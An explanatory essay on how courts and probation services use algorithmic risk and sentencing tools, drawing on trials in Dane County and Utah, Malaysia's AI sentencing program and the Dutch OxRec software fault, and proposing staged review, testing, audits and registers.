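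Once the judges understood the explanations, they generally ignored them, because they had to decide about the actual person. One said that an explanation would only leave them "more firmly convinced I was right". Another saw some use for the explanations and would question the PSA's mathematics if changing one fact moved the recommendation several steps. This judge might also ask at the hearing about an old missed court date if it had a large effect on the result.

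The researchers think legal training explains the confusion. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they rarely ask how a form would have scored somebody with a different past.

Eight judges are too few to show how most would react, and these eight saw the recommendation before deciding, so the study did not test the effect of forming a provisional view first. The study is still a warning for staged review, which relies on rerunning the form with changed facts. A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one could detain someone because of it. The burglar's lawyer would probably do better to say that the form adds two points for his client's age than to say that the client's risk would be low if he were 25.

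### When to release the output, and to whom

| Who sees the output, and when | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | It is quick and makes full use of an accurate tool | Nobody can measure how far it moved the judge |
| Everyone, after the provisional view | It leaves a record of the judge's first estimate | The judge may keep a poor first estimate |
| The parties, then the judge | Lawyers have more time to prepare objections | The score can reach the judge through the prosecutor's demand |
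| A second judge only | The first judge's view stays free of the score | It takes two judges |
| The judge, only if it differs sharply from the provisional view | Judges look at fewer scores | Shared mistakes stay hidden |

When a form is moderately accurate, the best default seems to be to release its output to everyone after the judge reaches a provisional view. The record this leaves is a stronger reason for doing so than protection against anchoring, on which the experiments conflict.

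Showing the parties the output first could undo much of the benefit of sealing it from the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail judges who claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. A prosecutor who sees a score of 50% might ask for eighteen months in prison instead of nine, and the judge could then anchor on the eighteen months without seeing the score. Even under the default order, the judge reads the prosecutor's demand before writing a provisional view, so sealing the output still leaves that demand as an anchor.

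A second judge could help in two ways. One judge could rule on objections to the output so that the judge who passes sentence never sees an excluded score. Or the first judge could decide without the output, and a second judge who has seen it could review the case if the decision and the output disagree. The court should make that referral automatic, because in Fogliato and colleagues' radiology study, people who had answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The case for both arrangements rests on reasoning rather than experiments in courts, and the cost would probably limit them to cases in which prison is a real possibility.

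Noti and Chen's own experiment is the closest test of showing the output only in some cases. They asked 1,096 lay people to predict the behaviour of 50 defendants each. In one group, a program used each person's first prediction to calculate whether seeing the tool's forecast was likely to help, and showed the forecast only in those cases, which was 37% of the time. This group scored 0.781 on the same scale as before, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the forecast after answering and 0.719 for people who never saw it.

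Participants also gave the forecast more weight when they saw it less often. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the forecast and 1 means adopting it, its influence was 0.81 in the group that saw it selectively and 0.32 in the group that always saw it. But its influence was also 0.77 in a group that saw it at random times, so most of the extra influence seems to come from rarity rather than good timing. Showing advice rarely could therefore be dangerous if the rule for releasing it picks the wrong cases.

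Compared with always showing the forecast, the selective method also cut false positives from 38% to 23% but raised false negatives from 42% to 51%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error a court considers worse.

Noti and Chen's program was itself a random forest, so using it in court would add a second tool for the parties to inspect. A simpler rule would release the score only if it differed from the judge's estimate by more than, say, 15 percentage points, but the judge can then work out some scores that the clerk keeps sealed. For example, the burglar's form can return only 15%, 30% or 50%, and the judge wrote 33%. Only the medium score, 30%, is within 15 points of that estimate, so if the clerk releases nothing, the judge knows that the score is medium.

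Reviewing the file only when the judge and the tool disagree would also miss errors that affect both, such as counting another man's theft conviction against the defendant. The parties should therefore receive the output and its breakdown in every case, even when the judge does not.

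## When a decision is the judge's own

Courts that use predictive tools usually insist that the judge still decides. Whether this is true in a given case depends on what the judge can do with the output and what the judge actually does with it. A working definition, which no law has adopted, has four conditions:

- The judge understands the output well enough to say what it measures and how often it is wrong.
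- The judge has information about the case that the tool lacks.
- The judge can depart from the output without suffering for it.
- The judge gives reasons that would still support the decision if someone deleted the score from them.

The penalty for departing from a tool's output can be informal. A judge may fear blame if a released person commits a crime, or a junior magistrate may be reluctant to contradict software that the chief judge has just launched.

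Applied strictly, the condition about reasons leads to the paradox that Villasenor and Foggo found in *Loomis*, because a score that changes nothing is useless. The condition is easier to apply to each part of a sentence separately. In the burglary case, the judge's reasons support the length of supervision without the score, but they do not support dropping the curfew without it. Relying on the score for the curfew is acceptable because a curfew is a precaution against risk and the judge had tested the figure. The punishment should be justified without the score, but a judge may base a precaution on a forecast after saying so and explaining why the forecast is credible.

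### Passing the legal tests and still deferring

The law usually requires less. European Union law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a decision can fall outside the restriction if a person takes a real part in it. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court required that the score not determine the sentence and that the judge name other factors that independently support it.

A second judge in the burglary case might have a dozen sentencing hearings that morning and no sealed file. Nobody has corrected the bail entry, so the risk rating on the form is "high". The judge reads it, sends the man to prison for nine months and gives four reasons: he broke in at night, he has a conviction for theft, he once breached a court order, and the risk assessment is unfavourable. This decision would probably pass both tests, because a person made it and three of the four reasons have nothing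 to do with the tool.

Now suppose the score on the form had been "medium". The same judge orders supervision and again gives four reasons: the man is young, he has started an apprenticeship, he has only one earlier conviction, and his assessed risk is moderate. The sentence has changed only because of the label, since the man and his history are the same. Each set of reasons looks respectable by itself, but without the score neither explains why the judge chose one sentence over the other. An appeal court would see only one of the two judgments, so it could easily miss the score's effect. That effect would be much easier to spot if the judge had recorded a provisional view before seeing the form.

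In real cases, deference to a tool can be more open. PBS Wisconsin reported on a bail hearing in Dane County for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over an alleged attack on his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the public defender asked for a signature bond, which requires no payment. The official deciding the case called it "a close call", ordered the signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Everyone in the room knew what had decided the matter. But when a case is this close, even a weak score can determine whether someone must pay to leave jail.

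### The Dane County trial

One hearing cannot show how often this happens. Dane County also held the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judicial decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received the PSA scores and the county's recommendation in a randomly selected half of first hearings, and received neither in the other half. The researchers then followed the cases for two years.

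According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, the commissioners also had a police officer's sworn account of every incident, and defence lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job, family and time in the area.

Seeing the PSA changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. An increase in cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

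Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published counts from 1,891 cases that show how often the commissioners agreed with the tool:

| | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner ordered one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner ordered it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
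| Agreed with the tool overall | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Ordered cash bail overall | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Commissioners agreed with the tool in three cases out of four when they saw it and in seven out of ten when they did not. Showing it to them therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If the county had reported only the first rate, commissioners would have seemed to rely heavily on the tool. The two rates are easy to mix up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, which in these counts is the rate for those who did not receive it.

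The last row shows why an average can also mislead. Commissioners agreed with the tool more often both when it was strict and when it was lenient, so the overall use of cash bail barely changed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the average effect as negligible but reports that decisions became more lenient for women.

The changed decisions did not lead to better results. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and Danser and colleagues found no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioners' error rate stayed the same. Danser and colleagues think this is probably because the PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County and because bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of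 those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision, so even an excellent forecast could have prevented little.

The trial is an imperfect measure of how much judges defer to the score. The lawyers saw the PSA too, so some of the change in decisions may have come from what they asked for. The result also depends on who was deciding. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reran the data with simulated judges who responded to the score in different ways, to see how much the measured effect would change. The earlier analyses covered only first arrests, as *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) notes, so they cannot show how much weight the score carries when the same person is arrested again.

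### The same tool in Utah

In a randomized trial in four Utah counties, judges had much less information. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that Utah judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. For a randomly selected group of defendants, they also had the PSA.

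These judges were far stricter than the PSA. Without seeing it, they set cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw it, the figure was 46.1%. The published percentages imply that, overall, judges agreed with the PSA in about 42% of cases without seeing it and 48% after seeing it.

Agreement was therefore much lower than in Dane County, but showing the tool raised it by about the same amount, six points. Only the change in agreement measures the tool's influence, because the level mostly reflects how strict the local judges and the local recommendation are.

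When judges saw that the tool recommended release, they still set cash bail about 72% of the time. They clearly felt free to depart from the recommendation, but they had little information that the tool lacked, apart from the charge and the officer's account. Many of their departures may have reflected a stricter policy on bail rather than special knowledge of the defendant.

### Virginia, COMPAS and the wider evidence

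The best-known study of sentencing, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), examined a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify lower-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often overrode it. Defendants' age, marital status and employment helped predict lenient departures. Race helped predict harsher ones, with longer sentences for Black defendants, so a decision can be unfair even when it is entirely the judge's own.

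Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. Like a validation study, the simulation can use only data on what released people did, so it may understate the risk of those whom judges imprisoned.

Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025) raise a different concern about COMPAS. According to Kopsaj and Sbaragli's summary in *The algorithm as judge* (2025), the tool tilts outcomes against defendants by treating detention as the cautious choice. Judges rarely learn how uncertain the scores are and may therefore trust them too much. This concern is about what could happen if judges act on the scores, not how often they do, so it is compatible with the small effects in the trials. Understanding the output still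 matters, because a judge who follows COMPAS without knowing about the tilt has accepted someone else's view of which mistake is worse.

Older studies without random assignment suggest larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 of them by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk tools reduced incarceration with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of defendants would otherwise have been locked up, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.63, and the share to

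0.63 / (1 + 0.63) ≈ 0.39, or 39%

More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, since courts often adopt a tool together with other reforms that also reduce incarceration. An 11-point drop would be important if it were real, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the randomised evidence and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

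### Independence or neglect

A small effect reassures people who fear that judges simply follow predictive tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the available evidence and note that the tool's influence in Virginia declined over time. They think this should ease worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough.

The evidence supports this only in part, because judges can override a tool often and still miss its mistakes. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases, and in 50 of them the score rests on a wrong input. The judges never check the inputs, but they override the tool in 300 of the other cases because they favour stricter conditions. Their 30% override rate makes them look independent, even though they accepted all 50 wrong scores. To measure automation bias, researchers would have to look at what judges do when the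 tool is wrong, and neither trial reported results for cases with faulty inputs.

A judge who never looks at the score keeps full control of the decision but may miss an accurate warning that could have prevented an error. A low rate of agreement with the tool could come from a judge who ignored the score or from one who studied it carefully and had a good reason to reject it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) come closer to distinguishing good departures from bad ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the 62 judges in the study did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. Both groups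 had extra information, so meeting the second condition in the definition does not guarantee a good decision. The written reasons should show whether the judge used that information sensibly.

### Malaysia's sentencing tool

The Malaysian tool is a harder case for the definition than the PSA, because it recommends the sentence itself. Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company, built it from cases that courts in Sabah and Sarawak decided between 2014 and 2019. In 2021, courts in Peninsular Malaysia began using a version too.

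The Sabah program's first day in court, 19 February 2020, included two sentences for possessing methamphetamine. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first hearing. A 26-year-old man pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams. His lawyer asked for a good-behaviour bond, and the prosecutor asked for custody. After hearing both, the magistrate opened the program on a large screen and entered the weight of the drug and facts such as the man's age, job and previous convictions. The program recommended nine months. The magistrate asked the man whether he still wished to plead guilty and invited both sides to comment. They stood by their earlier submissions, and the magistrate sentenced him to nine months.

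This resembles staged review in some ways. Both sides argued first, everyone saw the inputs and the output, and the parties could respond before the sentence. But the magistrate recorded no view before clicking the button, and the parties had nothing specific to respond to. The magistrate announced that the recommendation had an estimated probability of 52.56%, with no reported explanation of what that meant. Two years later, Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, were still working out what such a percentage could be, and had to hypothesise about the tool's basic components from what the judgment in the second case disclosed.

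That second case was *PP v Denis P Modili*. The defendant, a 43-year-old father of seven, had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams and was already serving eight months for using drugs. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for less than five months and objected to the tool. He argued that it breached Article 5(1) of the Federal Constitution, under which the state may take away a person's liberty only in accordance with law, and Article 8(1), on equality before the law, according to the Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020). He also said that the court should consider only the material before it, and that a recommendation might influence the magistrate even though the court could ignore it.

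The magistrate replied that the tool would help by using data based on both sides' arguments, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). That is hard to reconcile with the inputs at the first hearing, which were personal details and the weight of the drug. GovInsider also lists past acquittals among the inputs, while The Sun mentions previous convictions. A defence lawyer would need to know which is right, because an acquittal should not lengthen a sentence.

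The tool recommended ten months and the magistrate imposed twelve, to run alongside the existing sentence. The judgment explained that the longer term would send a clear message to other offenders. Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026) follows this case and two later ones:

| Case | Recommendation | Sentence | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis*, 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without explanation |
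| *Adrian Kheung*, causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | No appeal mentioned |
| *Sukerdi*, 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

Nobody appears to have asked in court why the tool proposed ten months for 0.01 grams and nine months for sixteen times as much. The reason may have been Denis's other drug sentence or his age. The lawyer could have found out by rerunning the program with one fact changed at a time, but had no access to it outside the hearing. Members of the courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam (2021, *Seeing Eye to AI*) that the model was confidential, though the judiciary planned to own it in future so that defendants could see how it worked.

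### Whether the magistrate decided for herself

At first sight, *Denis* shows that the magistrate was independent, because she rejected the recommendation. But she may have started from the tool's ten months and added two. Using the measure of influence from the experiments on provisional views, if she would have given twelve months anyway, the tool had no influence at all. If she had been thinking of eighteen, it was strong:

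(12 − 18) / (10 − 18) = 0.75

Nobody recorded a first estimate, so the sentence is consistent with either account. It was therefore reasonable for the lawyer to fear that a recommendation could affect even a court that was free to ignore it, and the reported outcome does not disprove that.

The same problem affects the figures on how often judges follow the tool. Chandran (2022), in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. In Sabah and Sarawak, judges followed the recommendation in a third of cases. Some gave less because of mitigating factors, and others gave more because they thought the proposed sentence would not deter people. (Chandran also writes that the judge followed the recommendation in Ismail's case, which conflicts with the reports from the day of the hearing.)

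The one-third figure is not directly comparable with Dane County's 75%. Dane County's commissioners chose between two options, so they would often have matched the tool by chance. A Malaysian magistrate can choose any number of months, and if the institute counted only exact matches, a sentence of eleven months would count as a departure from a recommended ten. There was also no comparison group that did not see the tool, so the one-third figure cannot show whether the tool moved sentences closer to its recommendations. The courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam that magistrates used the tool in more than 90% of cases, but that figure measures only how often they ran it.

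Whether magistrates can freely depart from the tool's recommendations is uncertain. The Chief Judge told GovInsider that the tool had never compromised a judge's discretion, and the departures in both directions support him. But Ismail told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its answer without question. Official language may add to the pressure to follow the tool. After the first hearings, the then Chief Judge praised the fact that the accused could reconsider his guilty plea once he knew "the likely sentence". If courts present a recommendation as the likely sentence, a magistrate who departs from it goes against an expectation the court created, and a defendant who keeps his plea because he expects ten months has reason to feel misled when he gets twelve.

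As of June 2025, there was little evidence to settle the matter. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) announced interviews with Malaysian judges and magistrates because little was known about whether they trusted the tool or felt limited by it.

### Reasons for following or departing

Written reasons can supply some of the missing evidence if they state what the output changed. In the burglary case, a useful record would fit on half a page:

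| What the judge records | In the burglary case | How an appeal court could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The provisional view | Eighteen months of supervision with a curfew, risk about one in three | See what moved after the output arrived |
| The output the judge used | 4 points, with the local rate of 23% in place of 30% | Check that the judge did not use the old score of 5 |
| What the output changed | The judge dropped the curfew | Reconsider only the curfew if the rate proves wrong |
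| Why it deserved that weight | The local study covered 400 people in his band | Test whether the evidence supports the reliance |
| What the output did not affect | The length of supervision | Leave the length alone unless there is another ground |

If a later study showed that the local rate was really 35%, the appeal court could use the record to see whether the mistake had affected the whole sentence.

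Judges should have to explain their reasons for following an output as well as for departing from it. If they had to give reasons only for departures, disagreeing would always mean extra work, which a busy judge could avoid by agreeing. Requiring reasons in both cases would take more time overall, but when the output changed nothing, the judge could say so in one sentence and cite the provisional view as support.

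Different reasons for departing from the tool need different checks. If the judge relied on a fact that the tool lacks, such as the apprenticeship, an appeal court can look for evidence of it. If the judge thought an input was wrong, staff can rerun the form. If the judge departed on grounds of proportionality, appeal courts routinely handle that as a question of law. General distrust of the tool is harder to review in a single case. A judge with that view should apply it to every defendant, and a court administrator with a year of records could see whether the judge distrusted only the lenient scores, or only those of Black defendants. The Virginia study found its racial pattern by comparing many departures.

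Reasons are still imperfect evidence because, as Mohd Nizam notes, people do not always know why they decided something. If a judge's final sentences repeatedly match the tool's output but the judge's provisional views do not, an appeal court should be sceptical of reasons that never mention the tool's influence.

Appeal courts should explain their decisions too. In *Sukerdi*, the defendant argued that the ten months recommended by the tool were excessive. The High Court answered that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. Courts ordinarily uphold sentences this way, but the answer doesn't show whether the magistrate weighed the recommendation or copied it. In *Denis*, the High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why. If it thought ten months was already too long for 0.01 grams, magistrates across Sabah needed to know that the tool's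 figures for tiny amounts were too high. If it objected only to the two extra months, the problem was the magistrate's reason for exceeding a sound recommendation.

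## Faults that no one in the courtroom can see

A judge can check every input, record a provisional view and give careful reasons, and still rely on a wrong number because the software miscalculated it. A risk tool in the Netherlands made this kind of mistake for more than seven years, while probation officers sent its results to prosecutors and courts.

### How the OxRec reaches a judge

The University of Oxford developed OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) in 2016. Dutch probation officers enter thirteen facts about a person, including age, sex, past violence, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. The program estimates the person's chance of committing any new offence, and of committing a violent one, within one year and within two. It also assigns a risk band. For general reoffending, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high.

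According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), the software then automatically copies the percentage and the band into the officer's report, which usually goes to the prosecutor or the court. Officers must use the OxRec whenever they advise on a suspect or convicted person, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention it, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the total is probably higher.

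The officer's advice can affect the sentence the prosecutor asks for, and a judge can consider that advice when deciding on prison or early release. But the Inspectorate did not study how much OxRec changed the officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed it, so nobody knows whether the software's mistakes changed any sentence.

### Three mistakes in the program

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the probation service's software had swapped them. It therefore overstated the risk for people outside prison and understated it for prisoners. The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had never been there. When forecasting general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

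The wrong weight probably did little harm by itself. The OxRec is a Cox model, in which a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w. The correct rate for drug users was therefore higher than the program's by a factor of

e^(0.571 − 0.512) = e^0.059 ≈ 1.06

If the program showed a risk of 30%, the correct figure would have been about 31.5%. The swap mattered more, and it also hid the six-month mistake:

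| Person | Correct formula | Formula the program used | Formula if programmers repair only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in prison | Non-prisoner | Prisoner, so the risk is too high | Correct |
| In prison for under six months | Prisoner | Prisoner, correct by accident | Non-prisoner, so the risk is too low |
| In prison for longer | Prisoner | Non-prisoner, so the risk is too low | Correct |

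The probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The letter mentions other changes but doesn't list them. If none of them changed the six-month rule, the repair made the program use the wrong formula for short-term prisoners for the first time.

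### How often the band was wrong

The Inspectorate calculated the risk for every possible combination of inputs, about 2.9 million, first with the correct formula and then as the probation service's program did it.

| Result of the faulty program | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

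The Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) estimates that in about 21% of cases the OxRec would have put the person in a different band for general reoffending, usually a higher one. In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), it put the share of recommendations with the wrong risk at about a quarter. Both figures come from a simulation that gives a very rare combination of facts the same weight as a common one, so neither is a count of real cases.

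This could also affect the direction of the errors. The form has four categories for time in prison, and the swap made the program understate the risk for people in the three that cover six months or longer. That is probably why the simulation found an understated risk in 75% of combinations. If most of the people whom officers advise on were not in prison, the mistakes in real cases may more often have overstated the risk.

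The 21% also includes the effect of deliberately omitting two factors that the original tool counted, migration background and severe mental illness. The probation service dropped migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would breach the Dutch constitution. Instead, the program adds 30.75% of that factor's weight to everyone's score, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had a migration background. There were no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the program assumes that nobody has one and understates the risk for those who do. The Inspectorate argues that the developers should have recalculated all the weights without the two factors. That would have been sounder, but a defendant has little reason to object that a tool ignored his ethnicity, so not all of the 21% is error in the ordinary sense.

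### Why publishing the formula was not enough

OxRec's developers had published its formula and weights in a scientific journal, so anyone with the article, a calculator and the thirteen answers could have worked out the correct result. But reading the article would not have revealed the mistake, because the published formula was right and the error was in the probation service's own program, where officers could not see the weights.

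Publication did help outsiders criticise the design. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity. The probation service decided there was no discrimination and did not try to measure it over the next five years. It replied that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. This defence is weak because a factor with so little effect is easy to remove.

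Staged review as described so far would probably have missed the swap too. The inputs would all have been correct, and running the same program again would have produced the same wrong answer. Among the combinations whose risk the program overstated, the average error was 6.2 percentage points. If a judge's provisional estimate was 33% and the tool returned 39%, nobody would suspect a programming mistake.

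A lawyer would have had a better chance of noticing the fault if she could have rerun the tool with changed facts. If her client was free and she entered a prison term of more than six months instead, the predicted risk would have tended to fall when it should have risen. But she might easily have explained this away, for example by supposing that long sentences deter people.

### What the officers made of the score

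Probation officers were best placed to notice strange results, because they met the people concerned and used the tool constantly, but their training made them less likely to do so. They heard in an internal podcast that their own judgment without the OxRec was as reliable as flipping a coin. For an officer who thought the risk was medium when the tool's result was low, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was only one or two points from the next band and adjusting the professional judgment accordingly. The average understatement was 4.9 points, so a distance of one or two points meant very little.

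The software showed officers the OxRec result and immediately asked for their final judgment. Officers had to give reasons if they departed from the result. Their judgment matched it in 78% of cases, but there was no comparison group like Dane County's, so that figure does not measure the tool's influence.

The Inspectorate also interviewed five officers. They said that they gave the OxRec the same weight as their own assessment, that they had to think and explain less because of it, and that it could settle doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. An earlier study by the university VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec and the person's offence history influenced officers' judgments most. The researchers did not consider the OxRec decisive, although it was the strongest factor in judgments about violence.

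If the officer's opinion is partly based on the score, a judge can receive the same mistake twice, once as "OxRec: medium" and once as a professional's view that the risk is medium. The officer appears to confirm the score independently, and the judge cannot see that both ratings depend on the same faulty program.

### Seven months until the suspension

The Inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025, but the service did not suspend the OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report became public. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in between, though some of these uses came after the swap was repaired. In a written exchange with a member of parliament, the state secretary for justice said the service waited because officers first needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of their advice (Struijs and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid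 Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026).

That explanation is understandable, but it shows how much the officers had come to depend on a tool that was only supposed to support them. A probation service that makes a tool compulsory should have a tested way of working without it, so that it can stop using it within days. Dutch officers now assess risk themselves, with checks such as a second officer reviewing the advice. The ministry wants them to use the OxRec again once the service has verified all the software and made the other improvements. The state secretary promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

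### Test cases with known answers

The cheapest way for a court or probation service to protect against this kind of fault is to run the program on invented people whose correct scores someone has already worked out, then compare the program's scores with the correct ones. The Inspectorate found that the probation service had too few software tests to detect the mistakes.

Such a test does not need many cases. Suppose testers had picked 20 of the simulated combinations at random and checked only whether the band for general reoffending was right. The chance of missing the fault would have been

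0.788²⁰ ≈ 0.009, or just under 1%

For violent reoffending, where fewer bands were wrong, it would have been

0.942²⁰ ≈ 0.30, or 30%

Comparing the percentages is therefore better. The Inspectorate found that every prediction was wrong, though some differences disappeared after rounding, so a few test cases could have revealed the error. The cases should include someone outside prison, a short-term prisoner and a long-term prisoner, each with and without drug problems. Testers should repeat the whole set after every change, because correcting one mistake can expose another, as the six-month rule shows.

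Someone who has not worked on the program should calculate the expected answers from the original publication, because the programmers may repeat their own misunderstanding. Outsiders cannot do this if the formula is secret, so publication is still valuable even though it did not prevent the Dutch mistake. The authority could file the latest test results with the other documents at stage 1. The defence could then see whether the program gives the right answers without hiring an expert.

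Test cases can show only whether the program follows its formula. They would not reveal that OxRec's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, or that the Dutch service defined eleven of the thirteen factors differently from the developers. For example, the developers counted people as employed only if they had paid work, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children.

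### Certification and audits

Lasagni and Contissa model their certification of criminal court tools on the EU's rules for medical devices, which have four risk classes. Manufacturers can assess the least risky devices themselves, but the most dangerous require a qualified outside body and a group of experts. They would set a court tool's class by its purpose and the stage of the case. A company would have to document the tool's design, data and user training, and prove that the tool suits its intended purpose.

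Certifying the OxRec formula alone would not have caught the mistakes, which were in the program that the probation service used. Researchers had already tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people before its introduction and lowered its forecasts because they were too high. Certifiers would have to test the installed program and suspend the certificate after any change until someone had retested it. Because Lasagni and Contissa's certification would also cover the users and their rules, certifiers could have objected to the coin-flipping podcast too.

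Certification also creates a risk that a judge will treat the certificate as proof that the score is right and refuse to hear an objection. The certificate should show only that the tool has passed certain tests, and the defendant should still be able to argue that the tool failed in their case.

Periodic audits would look for faults that appear later. Lasagni and Contissa suggest that a public body, such as a special parliamentary committee, could carry out these audits nationally. They also suggest that auditors could inspect secret source code without publishing it. A committee would give the public some control, but it would need programmers to find a swapped formula.

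The Dutch investigation shows that an audit with good access can find faults that a tool's users miss. The Inspectorate examined the code, its version history and the design documents, and interviewed staff. In ten months it found a fault that the probation service had missed for seven years. No single person or body had been responsible for using and maintaining the risk tools. But this was the Inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms, so the fault could have lasted much longer if the Inspectorate had started with another public service.

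An audit should also check what people do with the output. Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026) reports that, according to the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, an algorithm can predict well without improving results for society. The bureau therefore wants evaluations to cover the algorithm, the human decisions and the measures that follow. For a risk tool, that would include the effect on advice and sentences, which the Inspectorate left out.

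### What a public register can show

People can at least learn from a public register that a tool exists. The Dutch justice ministry says its high-risk AI systems and other high-impact algorithms have been in the national register since the end of 2025.

Registers can have gaps, however, even for tools meant to help people. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (December 2026) reported that the Dutch benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm, despite criticism from the national audit office in May 2025. The agency uses it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help.

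An ordinary register entry for OxRec would have described the formula correctly without revealing the swap. A more useful register would list every version of the software, the dates when courts received its results, the latest test results and any known mistakes. A lawyer could then check whether her client's score came from a faulty version.

### A second tool on appeal

Lasagni and Contissa also propose a new right for defendants. If a court relied wholly or partly on one tool, the defendant could have a second tool repeat the assessment on appeal. The second tool would have to come from a different company, with different programmers and a different method. Each judicial district would keep a range of certified tools for this purpose. The idea comes from aviation, where several different systems process the same information so that a failure in one does not go unnoticed. Lasagni and Contissa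 think the right would also help defendants who cannot afford an expert.

A second tool could have exposed the swapped formulas, because a separate team is unlikely to make the same coding mistake. But one appeal would probably not have been enough. Good tools can differ considerably about the same person because they use different facts. Suppose two sound tools differ at random, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A coding mistake of 6 points would be hard to notice in one case. If someone compared 400 cases, random differences would mostly cancel out, leaving an average gap with a standard error of only

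10 / √400 = 0.5 points

An average gap of 6 points would then be easy to see. It could still have a cause other than a fault, such as different definitions of reoffending. But if tool X consistently gave higher scores than the second tool for people outside prison and lower scores for prisoners, a programmer would have a good idea where to look for a fault. The second tool may therefore be more useful for regular checks across many cases than as something a defendant has a right to use on appeal.

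Comparing labels would be misleading, because two tools could estimate the same risk and label it differently. The Dutch probation service also uses the STATIC-99R, a tool for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. A risk of 19.6% counts as high on the STATIC-99R, while the OxRec's high band starts at 30% for violent reoffending and 50% for general reoffending. The appeal court would have to compare percentages for the same kind of offence over the same period.

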